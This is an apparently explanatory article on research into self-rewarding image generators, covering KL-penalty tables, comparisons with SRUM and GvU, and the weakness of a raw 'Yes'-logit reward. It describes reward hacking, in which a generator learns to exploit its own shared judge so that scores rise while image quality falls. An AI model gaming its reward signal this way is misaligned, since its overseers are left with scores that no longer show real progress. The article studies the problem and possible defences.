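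These results don't mean that a model's own judgement is better than an outside judge's. The repaired version combined self-reward with scores from three preference models, while the Qwen version used one judge, which scored only finished images. No experiment combined Qwen's scores with self-reward or tested the extra noise levels without anchors. The extra noise levels probably wouldn't have prevented capture on their own, because Show-o2 still scored slightly below its untrained version on both benchmarks with evenly scheduled anchors on one image in 64.

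More outside scoring didn't always help. When the panel scored every image, the panel's average score rose by 1.39, compared with 0.34 in the full repair, yet GenEval reached only 0.515. The generator had apparently learned to get higher scores from the panel without following prompts much better. External judges miss some flaws too, and mixing two imperfect signals may work because both are less likely to overrate the same image.

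### Why staying close to the original model was not enough

A common safeguard in reinforcement learning is a KL penalty, which lowers the training objective as the model's behaviour moves away from a reference version. Chen and Pan tried six penalty strengths and no penalty, with five runs each. They wanted the self-reward to rise by at least 1.9 while the panel's score fell by no more than 0.17. They had seen a gain of 1.9 with a locked judge and anchors on one image in 16.

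| Penalty strength | Gain in self-reward | Change in panel's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.89 | −1.19 |
| 0.3 | 2.39 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | −0.48 |
| 0.7 | 1.41 | −0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | −0.07 |

None of the 35 runs met both conditions. A weak penalty allowed capture, and a strong one prevented most change of any kind. This makes sense if the misleading images are ones the original model could plausibly have drawn, because the penalty discourages unfamiliar behaviour but doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt.

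The experiment is limited evidence against the KL penalty, because all 35 runs used a shared judge and don't show how a penalty would work with a locked one. Chen and Pan also measured learning by the rise in self-reward, which capture makes unreliable, so a model with a small gain in self-reward could still have learned something useful. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a KL penalty doesn't reliably stop the decline unless it also stops most of the training.

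### Why other methods reported gains

The conflict with SRUM is easier to explain than the one with GvU. For SRUM, Jin and colleagues had BAGEL score about 6,000 images before training and never updated those scores, so the generator couldn't respond to the rewards by producing new images that exploited the judge. Chen and Pan's generator produced 24,000 images during a run, and each update could move it further towards whatever the judge overrated. SRUM also mostly trains BAGEL to imitate its existing images, with more weight on the better parts, which limits how far training can go wrong.

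The judges also had different tasks. BAGEL scored individual regions of rendered pictures and gave reasons, while Scale-RAE's much smaller language model gave image features a single "Yes" score. SRUM's gains, which conventional scorers confirmed, show that one limited round of self-reward can help, but not that a longer run or several rounds would be safe.

GvU is harder to reconcile with capture. A shared judge scores new images throughout GRPO training, so both exploitation and rewriting should be possible, yet Pan and colleagues reported a large GenEval gain for X-Omni. They used a KL penalty, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the gain, because in Chen and Pan's experiments a penalty reduced the damage without producing a gain.

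The form of the question may matter more. GvU measures how probable the whole prompt is given the image, so an image earns more reward when it makes the prompt's words more probable than their alternatives. Chen and Pan's reward is the raw logit for "Yes", with no comparison to "No". Suppose one image gives "Yes" a logit of 12 and "No" a logit of 10, while another gives them 13 and 14. Considering only these two words, the probability of "Yes" is 88% for the first image and 27% for the second, but the second gets the higher reward. Using the difference between the two logits as the reward would avoid this weakness, but Chen and Pan don't report testing it.

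The image format could also matter. Scale-RAE's generator produces continuous features, which training can adjust in very small steps to raise the judge's score. X-Omni chooses its image tokens from a fixed codebook, which may limit such adjustments. Rendering the image before judging it might also help, because the decoder could discard details that affect the judge but not the visible picture. These explanations are plausible but untested.

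Self-reward may also help at first and do harm later. The earlier calculation with seen and unseen errors reached a ceiling because the judge accepted unseen errors as often as right images. If the judge accepts 90% of unseen errors but only 80% of right images, the share of right images rises from 40% to 61% after two rounds, then falls to 38% by the tenth. A researcher who stopped early would report a large improvement. Chen and Pan give benchmark scores only for the end of training, so it is unclear whether Scale-RAE's GenEval score also rose before it fell.

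Pan and colleagues also claim that better generation strengthens the model's fine-grained visual understanding, whereas Chen and Pan found that training damaged the shared judge. Both findings could be true, since the first comes from standard understanding tests and the second from tests using matching and non-matching images for the same prompt. A model might answer questions about photographs as well as before but become worse at noticing when its own images narrowly fail to match a prompt. To find out which differences matter, researchers would need to train the same model with both rewards and have external judges assess its images throughout training. Neither group reports such a comparison.
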